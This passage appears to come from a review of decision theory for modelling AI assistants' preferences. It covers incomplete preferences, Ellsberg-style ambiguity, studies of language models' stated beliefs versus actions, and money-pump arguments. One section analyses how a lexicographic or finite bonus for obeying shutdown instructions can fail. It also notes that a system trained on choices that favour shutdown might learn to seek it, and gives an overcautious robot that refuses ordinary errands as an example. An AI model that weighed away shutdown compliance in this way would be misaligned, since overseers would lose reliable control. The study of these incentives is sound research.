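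He responds with a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. He objects that averaging loses information about how good and bad features combine. For example, an even chance of (+4 oranges, −2 apples) or (−2 oranges, +4 apples) has the same average as an even chance of (+4, +4) or (−2, −2), but only the second lottery has a result the consumer clearly wants.

Francis and Gustafsson reject the axiom with an example about two job offers. The first pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The second gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The second averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly should prefer the first, even if they do not rank it against either possible result of the second.

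Repeated gambles also give a reason to accept independence. A consumer who took the fruit gamble 100 times would almost certainly end up with more apples and more oranges. Under Negative Dominance, they may prefer the whole package, because some of its possible totals are better than no trade, but they may not prefer any single gamble. This policy is consistent, but a developer would find it awkward in an assistant that faces thousands of similar choices.

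The same experiment would test whether a set of expected utility functions is the right model of an AI system. It is the wrong model if an assistant does not rank either of two trades against making no trade, yet declines an even chance of the two when every plausible utility function favours taking that chance. Lederman's theory would allow this pattern but still require a preference for the sweetened gamble in Hare's case.

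### Giving up continuity instead

Some preferences are complete but violate continuity. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to do its tasks well, but to put any instruction about shutting down ahead of every task. Benavoli and colleagues first try to represent this with one utility function that adds a bonus γ for following the instruction:

utility = γ (if the assistant follows the instruction) + value of the tasks.

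Following the instruction means shutting down when a person asks and staying on otherwise. The assistant will reliably do this only if γ exceeds anything it could gain by disobeying. If one task is worth up to 10, a γ of 25 is enough for two tasks, but three tasks can be worth 30. No finite γ is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite γ fails too, because infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 2, so an obedient assistant would have no reason to do its task well.

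Lexicographic utility solves this with an ordered list of numbers. The first number shows whether the assistant follows the instruction, and the second is the value of its tasks. As in alphabetical order, the second number counts only if the first is tied, so every pair of options has a ranking. For example, [1, 2] is better than [0, 30], and [1, 10] is better than [1, 2].

The failure of continuity appears when there is some risk of disobedience. The assistant can choose either [1, 2] for certain or a gamble that gives [1, 10] with probability p and [0, 30] otherwise. The expected value of the gamble's first number is p, which is below 1 unless p is 1, so the assistant refuses the gamble even if the chance of disobeying is one in a million.

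A set of ordinary utility functions cannot represent these preferences either. If a function gives any weight to task value, a better result outweighs a small enough risk of disobedience. The only functions left give task value no weight, so they assign [1, 10] and [1, 2] equal utility. Aryal describes the same failure for lexicographic preferences in general. Zaffalon and Miranda prefer to work directly with the cone of preferred differences because it can represent such preferences without utility functions.

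An absolute priority can make a system useless if the instruction is vague or the consequences are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose top priority is "do not kill". It might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think an instruction to shut down is easier to handle because it is clear and because people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off.

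Even so, an assistant that can run code usually can't be certain that a plan won't interfere with its shutdown. If one plan is even slightly less likely to interfere than another, the assistant must choose it, however badly it does the task, so the second number will rarely matter. If the assistant instead ignores small differences in risk, its preferences can become circular. Suppose three plans carry risks of 0, 0.06% and 0.12%, the riskier plans do the task better, and the assistant ignores differences below 0.1 percentage points. It then prefers the second plan to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

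A large finite γ avoids the cycle by giving obedience a finite weight relative to the value of the tasks. If γ is 1,000 and disobeying could add 10 to that value, the assistant will accept up to a 1% chance of disobedience to gain those 10 points. The developer can at least see this weight and increase it.

The priority is also hard to learn from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, and most examples favour shutting down, the system learns that shutdown is good in general and has a reason to cause it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority in and learning only the value of the tasks.

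### Choosing among unranked options

A modeller who replaces one utility function with a set avoids attributing preferences that the assistant doesn't have. For example, a single averaged function implies that adding the bonus to debugging would make the assistant prefer debugging to translating, while the set containing u₁ and u₂ correctly implies that it would not.

A set of utility functions makes weaker predictions than a single function. The set doesn't predict what the assistant will do if it has to choose between A+ and B, so any choice rate is consistent with it. Adding functions can only remove strict preferences or leave them as they are, and an observer could make almost any data fit by adding enough of them. To guard against this, the observer can fix the set using some of the choices, test it on the rest, and report how many pairs it ranks and how many of those choices it predicts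 correctly. Suppose a single function ranks all 100 new pairs and predicts 75 choices correctly, while a set ranks 60 pairs and predicts 57 correctly. The set's predictions are more accurate (95% compared with 75%), but it makes none for the other 40 pairs.

Predicting those choices requires a further rule. The most permissive rule allows any option unless the agent prefers another available option to it. Prospectism is stricter and allows an option only if some weighted average of u₁ and u₂ ranks no available option above it. Suppose a third job, C, is worth 0.4 on both functions. The permissive rule allows C because it is unranked against both A and B. Prospectism excludes C because every weighted average gives it only 0.4 and gives either A or B at least 0.5. If the assistant can also toss a coin between A and B, which is worth 0.5 on both functions, the permissive rule excludes C as well.

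Kaivanto proposes choosing the option that comes first in the most completions, partly to stop an agent from losing money through a series of trades. Three strict rankings of A+, A and B are consistent with preferring A+ to A, and A+ comes first in two of them, so the agent should choose A+ over B. But the result depends on how many versions of each job are listed. If the observer adds a version of debugging with an even larger bonus, four rankings are possible, and translating (B) comes first in only one. Adding more versions of debugging would lower translating's share further, even though translating itself had not changed.

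A two-stage model describes behaviour with fewer assumptions about how the agent ought to choose. Benavoli and colleagues note that various human choices fit a procedure in which a person first removes any option that is worse than another available option, then picks from the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. An observer can estimate the two stages separately. If the assistant always takes A+ over A, but takes whichever of A+ and B comes first in the question, option order belongs in the second stage. Changing that order would then change its choices between the jobs without changing its preferences.

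## Modelling choice when probabilities or possible states are unknown

An assistant whose tastes are complete may still be unable to rank its options. For example, it may know exactly how much it values each job but have no idea how likely it is that the bug is in the file the user sent. The functions u₁ and u₂ described an assistant with unsettled tastes choosing between lotteries with stated odds. When the odds are not stated, gaps in an assistant's preferences can also come from its beliefs.

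Savage's theory does not allow such gaps, because it requires a full list of states, preferences over every act defined on them, and a single probability function that fits those preferences. Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, notes that the agent's act must also not influence which state is true. "The bug is in the file" meets this condition, but "the user is satisfied" does not, because the quality of the assistant's work affects the user's satisfaction. The probability of satisfaction therefore depends on which act the assistant chooses.

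### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg used thought experiments to argue that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In one version, Urn 1 holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn 2 holds 50 of each. A ticket names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn from that urn. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, according to a 1985 account by Einhorn and Hogarth quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). But many would rather bet on Urn 2, whichever colour they have to name. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that a large experimental literature has since documented the behaviour Ellsberg described.

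No single probability fits these choices. Let u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, so that a ticket's expected utility is its chance of winning. Someone who prefers red from Urn 2 to red from Urn 1 must think the chance of red from Urn 1 is below 0.5. If they also prefer black from Urn 2 to black from Urn 1, they must think the chance of black from Urn 1 is below 0.5 too, but the two chances have to add up to 1. Dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because every ticket has the same two prizes.

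Ellsberg's other well-known example uses a single urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion:

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer the first bet to the second and the fourth to the third. Yellow pays the same in the first two bets, and the same in the last two, so the sure-thing principle lets us ignore it. The first preference then implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies that they think black is more likely than red. They seem to prefer the bets with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

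### Sets of probabilities

Suppose an agent thinks that the chance of red from Urn 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The economist Truman Bewley proposed comparing acts by every probability function in such a set. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, give his rule as

f ≽ g exactly when E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in the set,

where E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of act f under the probabilities p. This is the unanimity rule from multi-utility representations, with several probability functions and one utility function. Bewley gives up completeness and keeps transitivity and independence. A ticket for red from Urn 1 is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and one for red from Urn 2 is worth 0.5, so the agent doesn't rank them.

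To predict a choice between unranked acts, Bewley added a status quo rule: the agent keeps what it has unless the alternative is better under every probability in the set. An agent that holds the Urn 2 ticket will swap it for the Urn 1 ticket only if it also gets something worth more than 0.1, since the Urn 1 ticket may be worth as little as 0.4. An agent that holds the Urn 1 ticket also needs more than 0.1 to swap, since its ticket may be worth as much as 0.6. Without that extra amount, the agent keeps whichever ticket the experimenter hands out first. To apply the rule to an AI system, the modeller has to decide what the status quo is, which might be doing nothing, carrying on with the current job, or taking the option that the prompt describes as the default.

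Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. It is one of several models of attitudes to unknown odds that *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) lists as responses to Ellsberg. The agent values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over every p in the set.

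A ticket from Urn 1 is then worth 0.4 for either colour, while a ticket from Urn 2 is worth 0.5. The agent picks Urn 2 both times, as in Ellsberg's example, and it does so whichever ticket it already holds. An observer can therefore tell the two rules apart by changing the status quo.

Maxmin gives every act a number, so preferences stay complete and transitive, but they violate independence. The agent values a ticket on red and a ticket on black from Urn 1 at 0.4 each, so independence requires a fair coin toss between the two tickets to be worth 0.4 as well. But if the chance of red is p, the toss wins with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so maxmin values it at 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker axiom, which requires mixing two acts with a third to preserve their ranking only when the third gives the same result in every state.

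The maxmin rule can make an agent very cautious. If the assistant thinks the chance of the bug being in the file could be anything from 0.5 to 0.95, maxmin values the debugging job at 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and picks translation at 0.7. If the range included 0, maxmin would value the debugging job at 0, however weak the evidence for that probability. The modeller therefore has to justify the width of the range.

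An agent's beliefs and tastes can both be unsettled. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) and Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) represent such an agent with a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. The agent prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every pair. These theories give up completeness for both beliefs and tastes but keep independence.

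The pairing can matter. Suppose that u(A) = 0.95 and u(W) = 0, and that the assistant's set holds two pairs:

| Chance the bug is in the file | u(B) | Value of debugging | Value of translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.855 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

Both pairs favour debugging, so the assistant prefers it. An observer who recorded the beliefs and tastes separately would also have to consider a 0.6 chance combined with a utility of 0.7 for translating. Translating would then score higher, 0.7 to 0.57, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the assistant has a gap. Zaffalon and Miranda explain that, in general, splitting a set of expected utilities into a set of probabilities and a set of utilities requires extra axioms about state-independence, which differ between theories.

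### Relaxing transitivity as well

Nakamura and Yanagita study a wider family of preferences that may violate both completeness and transitivity. The agent has several sets of probabilities, as if it were consulting several experts who each gave a range. It ranks f at least as high as g if at least one expert does so under every probability in that expert's range:

f ≽ g exactly when max over experts of [ min over that expert's p of (E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)]) ] ≥ 0.

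With one expert, this is Bewley's rule. If each expert instead has a single probability, one probability that favours an option is enough to prefer it. These preferences, which Lehrer and Teper called justifiable, are complete but not always transitive.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of red from Urn 1 between 0.3 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranks a sure payment worth 0.45 at least as high as the red ticket. The second ranks the ticket at least as high as a sure payment worth 0.48. If a single preference ordering included both rankings, then by transitivity 0.45 would be at least as good as 0.48, which is absurd.

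Nakamura and Yanagita prove that if the agent must never reverse two sure outcomes in this way, a ranking must also pass a second test, which requires every expert to have at least one probability that supports it. The ticket then no longer ranks above a sure payment worth 0.48, because the first expert's probabilities go no higher than 0.4. If preferences must also be complete, the agent averages the scores from the two tests. Compared with a sure payment worth c, the ticket scores 0.5 − c on the first test and 0.4 − c on the second. The average is 0.45 − c, so the ticket is worth exactly 0.45.

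These results affect how an observer should interpret the small-improvement test. Suppose an agent's probability of drawing red from Urn 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and it compares a ticket on red with sure payments worth 0.5 and 0.55. Under Bewley's rule, the agent does not rank the ticket against either payment. Under the justifiable rule, it is indifferent between the ticket and each payment, although it prefers 0.55 to 0.5. An agent that does not respond to a small improvement could therefore have either a preference gap or intransitive indifference, and its beliefs could be the same in both cases.

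### Unknown odds in language models

Tak and colleagues offered language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Most of the small open models they tested picked the urn with the known ratio almost every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. One model, Olmo3-7B Instruct, mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it appear neutral.

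This result is consistent with the model assigning a single probability to drawing red from the unknown urn. In the prompt Tak and colleagues print, only red wins, so a model that believed the unknown urn had fewer red balls than black would choose the known urn to maximise expected utility. To reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, the experimenter would also have to offer the same urns with black as the winning colour. If the model picked the known urn both times, no single probability would explain its choices.

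An AI assistant often has to estimate probabilities from past results. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models the same gambles in two forms. One form stated the probabilities, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, and the other listed 20 or 100 simulated payoffs. They compared the models' choices with those of 360 people and of a hypothetical agent that always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

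The models fell into two groups. Frontier reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like the payoff maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Replacing stated odds with a list of results moved every frontier model away from the payoff maximiser, but the shift was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Open reasoning models also shifted sharply in most cases. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the groups.

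A shift between the two forms isn't necessarily a mistake. If a gamble has paid out in 15 of 20 trials, its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. A maxmin agent that cared only about money would value a gamble for $100 at $51 given this record, and at $70 if told the chance was 70%. Ge and colleagues found that many models chose more like the payoff maximiser with 100 results than with 20, as one would expect if they were responding to the uncertainty. But the order of the gambles also strongly influenced the conversational models' choices, and no set of probabilities explains that effect.

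The benchmark is also narrower than expected utility theory, because an agent that dislikes risk can satisfy every axiom and still differ from the payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues built the study around three pairs of gambles similar to those economists have used to show that people depart from the standard theory, so the correlations may not hold for ordinary decisions.

### Why choices alone don't reveal beliefs

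Suppose an assistant thinks that the bug is equally likely to be in the file or elsewhere, and that its utilities don't depend on where the bug is. It values an act f at

0.5 × u(f(file)) + 0.5 × u(f(elsewhere)).

Another observer could claim that the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bug being in the file, and that its utilities are 0.625 times as large when the bug is there and 2.5 times as large when it is elsewhere. Every act has the same value under this description as before, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, so no choice between acts could show which observer is right.

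The same trick works for any probabilities q that are positive in every state. If the original model uses probabilities P and utility u, the observer sets

u′(x, s) = u(x) × P(s) / q(s).

Savage's state-independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes in that state unchanged. His theorem gives a unique P only if we also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption may matter a great deal to a developer. An assistant that keeps making backups may assign data loss a high probability, or it may assign it a low probability but a very low utility. Better information about the risk would change its behaviour much more in the first case than in the second.

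Asking the assistant for its probabilities provides evidence not available from its choices. Experimenters often pay people for accuracy, using a rule under which a person expects to earn the most by reporting their true probability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. A researcher therefore needs another way to check whether the reported probability is the belief behind the model's actions.

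### Testing stated probabilities against actions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't require knowing a model's utilities. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had an illness. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. They also knew whether each patient had the illness.

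They allow any utility that depends on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and they allow random noise in the choice. They don't let the utility depend on the other details of the case, because a model could then have a utility for doing whatever it happened to do with each patient. If the stated probability is the model's real belief, two conditions follow:

1. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action gives no further information about who is ill.
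2. As the stated probability rises, the model moves towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. With only two actions, it must not become less likely to diagnose the illness.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses half of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the others are, the first condition fails, because the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that data meeting both conditions could have come from a noisy utility maximiser that believes the stated probabilities. Such data don't prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet both conditions.

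They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though mostly by a small amount. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% on average for the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models, and by 15% for Llama. On the second condition, nine combinations showed a clear rise, six were consistent with a weak rise, and Llama on the fever task violated the condition.

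Random variation in the reports could explain some of the failures. Suppose the model's underlying belief is 34%, but it rounds this to 30% when asked for a number. Its decision may still reflect the 34%, in which case the action carries information missing from the report, even though both come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by treating each answer as a noisy sign of one hidden number. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then inferred the hidden number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

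For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered pairs of cases with different answers roughly 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above 33%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. All three imply the same threshold for an agent that maximises expected points. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet, while the strongest model they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little difference.

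These results are good evidence that one probability per event can summarise a capable model's decisions in such tasks. They don't show whether the model would obey Savage's theory with Ellsberg's urns, because no question offered a choice between known and unknown odds. A maxmin agent also acts on a single probability for an event if it only bets on one side of it. To distinguish the two theories, the experimenter would also need to offer bets against the event, because a maxmin agent uses a different probability for those.

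The belief may also belong to one conversation instead of the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who combines answers from separate conversations may therefore be averaging several beliefs, and could mistake disagreement between them for uncertainty within a single belief.

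### The gap between a belief and an action

A model can have the right information and still act badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a text maze. They estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and its values from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under those beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model chose.

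For example, suppose the estimated beliefs give a 70% chance that the model is in square X and a 30% chance that it is in square Y. Moving up is worth 1 from X and 0 from Y, while moving left is worth 0.2 from X and 0.8 from Y. Up has an expected value of 0.7 and left has 0.38, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.32. If the model learned its true position before moving, it could pick the better move in each square and average 0.94. That is 0.24 more than it would expect from moving up, so the information would be worth 0.24.

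Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The estimated beliefs became less precise over the same period, so the improvement probably didn't come from better knowledge of the maze. In another part of the study, Okcu and colleagues followed 682 changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning. Its answers to questions about its current position changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of them. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then tried to walk into it.

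The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it depends on estimates of both beliefs and values. The estimated values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the fall in the gap could come from a better fit. The model could also see the whole maze at every step, so the uncertainty in its estimated beliefs may come mostly from the method used to estimate them. The wall cases are easier to interpret because they don't rely on the estimated values, but three examples can't show how common such failures are.

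### When nobody can list the states

All these experiments had a fixed list of states, such as ill or not ill. Savage knew a complete list was unrealistic. He defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", but he applied his theory to small worlds, which group many detailed possibilities into a few states. In his best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into it. The only two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten.

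Bradley notes that more detail improves a decision only if it is relevant and the agent can judge it, which takes time and effort. The assistant may need only two states, "the bug is in the file" and "the bug is elsewhere". But if bugs in the file tend to be harder to repair without breaking something else, "program debugged" is worth less in the first state than in the second, and the small world violates the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in both.

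Adding a state called "something else happens" doesn't solve the problem of unknown states, because the modeller must also say what each act would yield in that state, which nobody knows. Bradley points out that some decisions can't be put in a decision table at all because the agent can't identify the options, the relevant factors or the consequences.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) starts from descriptions of acts instead. The agent chooses between short programs, such as "if the tests pass, then release the new version, else restore the old one". The modeller supplies a finite list of basic actions and a finite list of yes-or-no tests. If the agent's preferences over the programs satisfy certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent prefers programs with higher expected utility. A version of the theorem for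 incomplete preferences uses sets of probabilities and utilities.

The main axiom is called cancellation. Compare these two lists of programs:

- "if t then a else c" and "if t then b else d";
- "if t then b else c" and "if t then a else d".

When t is true, each list leads to a once and b once. When t is false, each leads to c once and d once. Because the lists offer the same things overall, an agent that ranks the first program in the first list at least as high as the first program in the second must rank the second program in the second list at least as high as the second program in the first. This is the sure-thing principle again, so the theory doesn't accommodate Ellsberg's choices once the programs describe his bets, and it helps much less with unknown odds than with unknown states.

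The main advantage of Blume and colleagues' theory is that it can treat two descriptions of the same event as different tests. They use an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures gave the number of patients who survived, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the figures gave the number who died. In Savage's theory, the two versions describe the same acts, so someone who changed their choice would have inconsistent preferences. In Blume and colleagues' theory, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests unless the agent's own theory of the world connects them, so a person who doesn't connect them can choose differently in the two versions and still have consistent preferences.

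This partly suits a language model, because its options reach it as text and different wordings often change its answers. If an assistant treats "90% of files survive" and "10% of files are lost" differently, an observer could model it as missing the connection between them instead of concluding that it has no utilities. But if every wording counts as a separate test, almost any sensitivity to wording becomes consistent. As with the list of outcomes, the observer has to decide beforehand which connections the assistant makes, perhaps by asking it whether pairs of statements are equivalent.

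The modeller also still has to supply the basic tests and actions. Blume and colleagues' agent can have its own view of which states are possible, but it describes them in a language that the modeller fixed at the start. An assistant with access to a computer can write new commands and get error messages that nobody anticipated, which that language may not cover.

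## Judging whether incomplete preferences survive a sequence of choices

A set of utility functions can describe an assistant that leaves two jobs unranked when it faces a single choice between them. An assistant that runs code or manages a project makes thousands of choices in a row, each affecting its later options. According to a well-known argument, incomplete preferences can't last under those conditions, because an agent that has them can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and a capable system would avoid doing so. If the argument works, a modeller who expects AI systems to become more capable can also expect them to fit a single utility function better.

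### The exploitation argument

Bales traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who gestured at it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks. In Bales's version it has three premises:

1. Exploitability. For each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
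2. Avoidance. AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness. Knowing that AGI will act as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together entail that AGI will satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that AGI will act as if it maximised expected utility. Informativeness is needed only to make that conclusion useful.

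Bales rejects all three premises as they stand. However, he suspects that the trading argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AGI's behaviour. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, holds that no such argument for completeness works for AI.

None of the theorems usually cited shows that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from the axioms and do not involve losses from trading. Dutch book theorems concern bets that lose money whatever happens, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics covers policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The claim that gaps lead to losses therefore needs a separate argument, with assumptions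 about how the agent chooses.

### A money pump for preference gaps

Let A− be the debugging job with slightly less computing time than usual. The assistant prefers A to A−, but it ranks neither of them against translating (B). A trader then makes two offers:

1. The assistant has A, and the trader offers B in exchange. The assistant doesn't rank the two, so it may accept.
2. The assistant now has B, and the trader offers A− in exchange. It doesn't rank these either, so it may accept again.

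If the assistant accepts both offers, it ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. An assistant that tosses a coin to decide each unranked swap will accept both a quarter of the time.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, asks what has to be true for this to count against the agent's preferences. The agent must know about both offers in advance, because losing to someone with more information need not be a sign of irrationality. He also relies on these principles:

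- Some slight worsening of either option leaves the gap in place. Gustafsson treats part of this as a stipulation about what separates a gap from indifference, but he assumes that it holds for both options if it holds for one.
- It is irrational to pay for something that one could knowingly have kept for free.
- If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices was irrational.
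- Only the options that are still available should guide a choice.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

When the trader offers A−, the assistant can no longer get A back, so only its attitude to B and A− should matter. Swapping B for A− therefore can't be irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson points out that giving up A is also the swap the agent would regret. By the last principle, it was irrational even if the assistant would then have kept B. This is surprising because the assistant would have been free to swap A for B if nobody had planned to offer A−. Someone who thinks that both swaps are permissible must conclude, by the third principle, that the preferences themselves are irrational.

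The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has questioned the third principle using a set of rankings, like the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences. Suppose one ranking, from best to worst, is B, A, A− and the other is A, A−, B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second. But both rankings place A above A−, so the two swaps together are irrational although each seems acceptable. Gustafsson replies that the example works only if the agent evaluates each offer as if it were the last. He adds that a rule against the whole series can't guide an agent unless it rules out some particular choice.

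Gustafsson also grants that these trades are a poor way to exploit anyone. The assistant's preferences don't require it to accept either offer. If it takes B and stops, the trader has only exchanged one job for another.

His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. If competent agents can keep incomplete preferences, neither argument applies to them as it stands.

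### Policies that avoid the loss

Thornley replies that an agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. An assistant that has given up A will then refuse A− and keep B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between A− and B and uses its memory of A only to decide between them.

The rule can't force the assistant to act against its preferences later, provided that they are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose it considers giving up A for a later choice between B and a third job, C. If both were worse than A, it would foresee this and keep A. So if it gives up A, at least one of them, say B, is not worse than A. The rule could then make it act against its preferences only by forbidding C when it prefers C to B. But the rule forbids C only if C is worse than A, and in that case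 B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A, contradicting the assumption that it isn't.

Gustafsson would object that the assistant can no longer get A by the time the trader offers A−, so it has no reason to let A affect the decision. That may be a good objection to the rule as a standard of rationality. But as Bales notes, most work on money pumps is about what is rational, while someone modelling an AI system wants to know what it will do. If training penalises a system for ending up with A− when it could have had A, the system can easily avoid the penalty by remembering A and turning down A−.

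A different policy is to accept a swap only for something the assistant strictly prefers. It would then keep A in the trades above. But if the trader offers B for A, and then A+ for B, the assistant refuses B and never gets the chance to trade for A+. It ends up with job A when it could have had A+, which it prefers.

To avoid both losses, the assistant has to look ahead. Under one rule, dynamic strong maximality, it lists every available plan and discards any that leads to a worse result than another. It also discards a plan if it is indifferent between that plan and a discarded one. It may follow any remaining plan, but it can't later switch to one that is worse than an earlier alternative. When the offers are B and then A−, it discards the plan that ends in A−. When they are B and then A+, it discards the plan of keeping A.

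| How the assistant chooses | Result when offered B, then A− | Result when offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin over unranked swaps | A 50%, B 25%, A− 25% | A 50%, B 25%, A+ 25% |
| Swaps only for something it prefers | A | A |
| Plans ahead and remembers | A or B | B or A+ |
| Ranks B between A and A+ | B | A+ |

The last assistant has complete preferences. The one that plans ahead has a gap, yet it avoids losses just as well.

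The comparison becomes harder when the assistant is unsure what the trader will offer. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that A+ will be available after the assistant takes B. Taking B, and then A+ if possible, has an expected utility of 0.6 on both of the utility functions used earlier. Keeping A is worth 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, so the assistant may do either. One objection is that keeping A is a mistake, because it is worse if A+ becomes available and no better by the assistant's own ranking if it doesn't. But the principle behind this objection is closely related to the one that Francis and Gustafsson showed leads to cycles.

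Avoiding losses doesn't guarantee consistent choices either. Suppose an assistant has cyclic preferences: it prefers debugging to translating, translating to summarising, and summarising to debugging. It starts with debugging, and a trader offers it summarising, then translating, then A−, a worse version of debugging. If it judges each offer separately, it accepts all three and ends up worse off than it started. If it plans ahead, it can accept the first two offers and refuse A−, even though it would choose A− over translating if those were the only two jobs on offer. No utility function over the jobs fits both choices, but the trader has gained nothing for free. Unlike an assistant with a gap in its preferences, this one has to act against a preference to avoid the loss. Philosophers call this way of choosing resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against it.

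### Whether planning closes the gaps

There is a better argument that gaps tend to disappear, which looks at many choices together. Suppose half of the assistant's sessions start with job A, and the user offers to swap it for B. The other half start with B, and the user offers to swap it for A+. Each session ends after one offer. With the utility functions from before, the assistant's four possible policies have these average results:

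| Swap A for B? | Swap B for A+? | Results over many sessions | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Half B, half A+ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | All B | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Half A, half A+ | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Refusing every swap does worse on both functions than accepting every swap. Tossing a coin each time also does worse, because it averages 0.55 on both. An assistant that considers all its sessions in advance will therefore avoid these two policies, as will a developer who chooses a policy for it.

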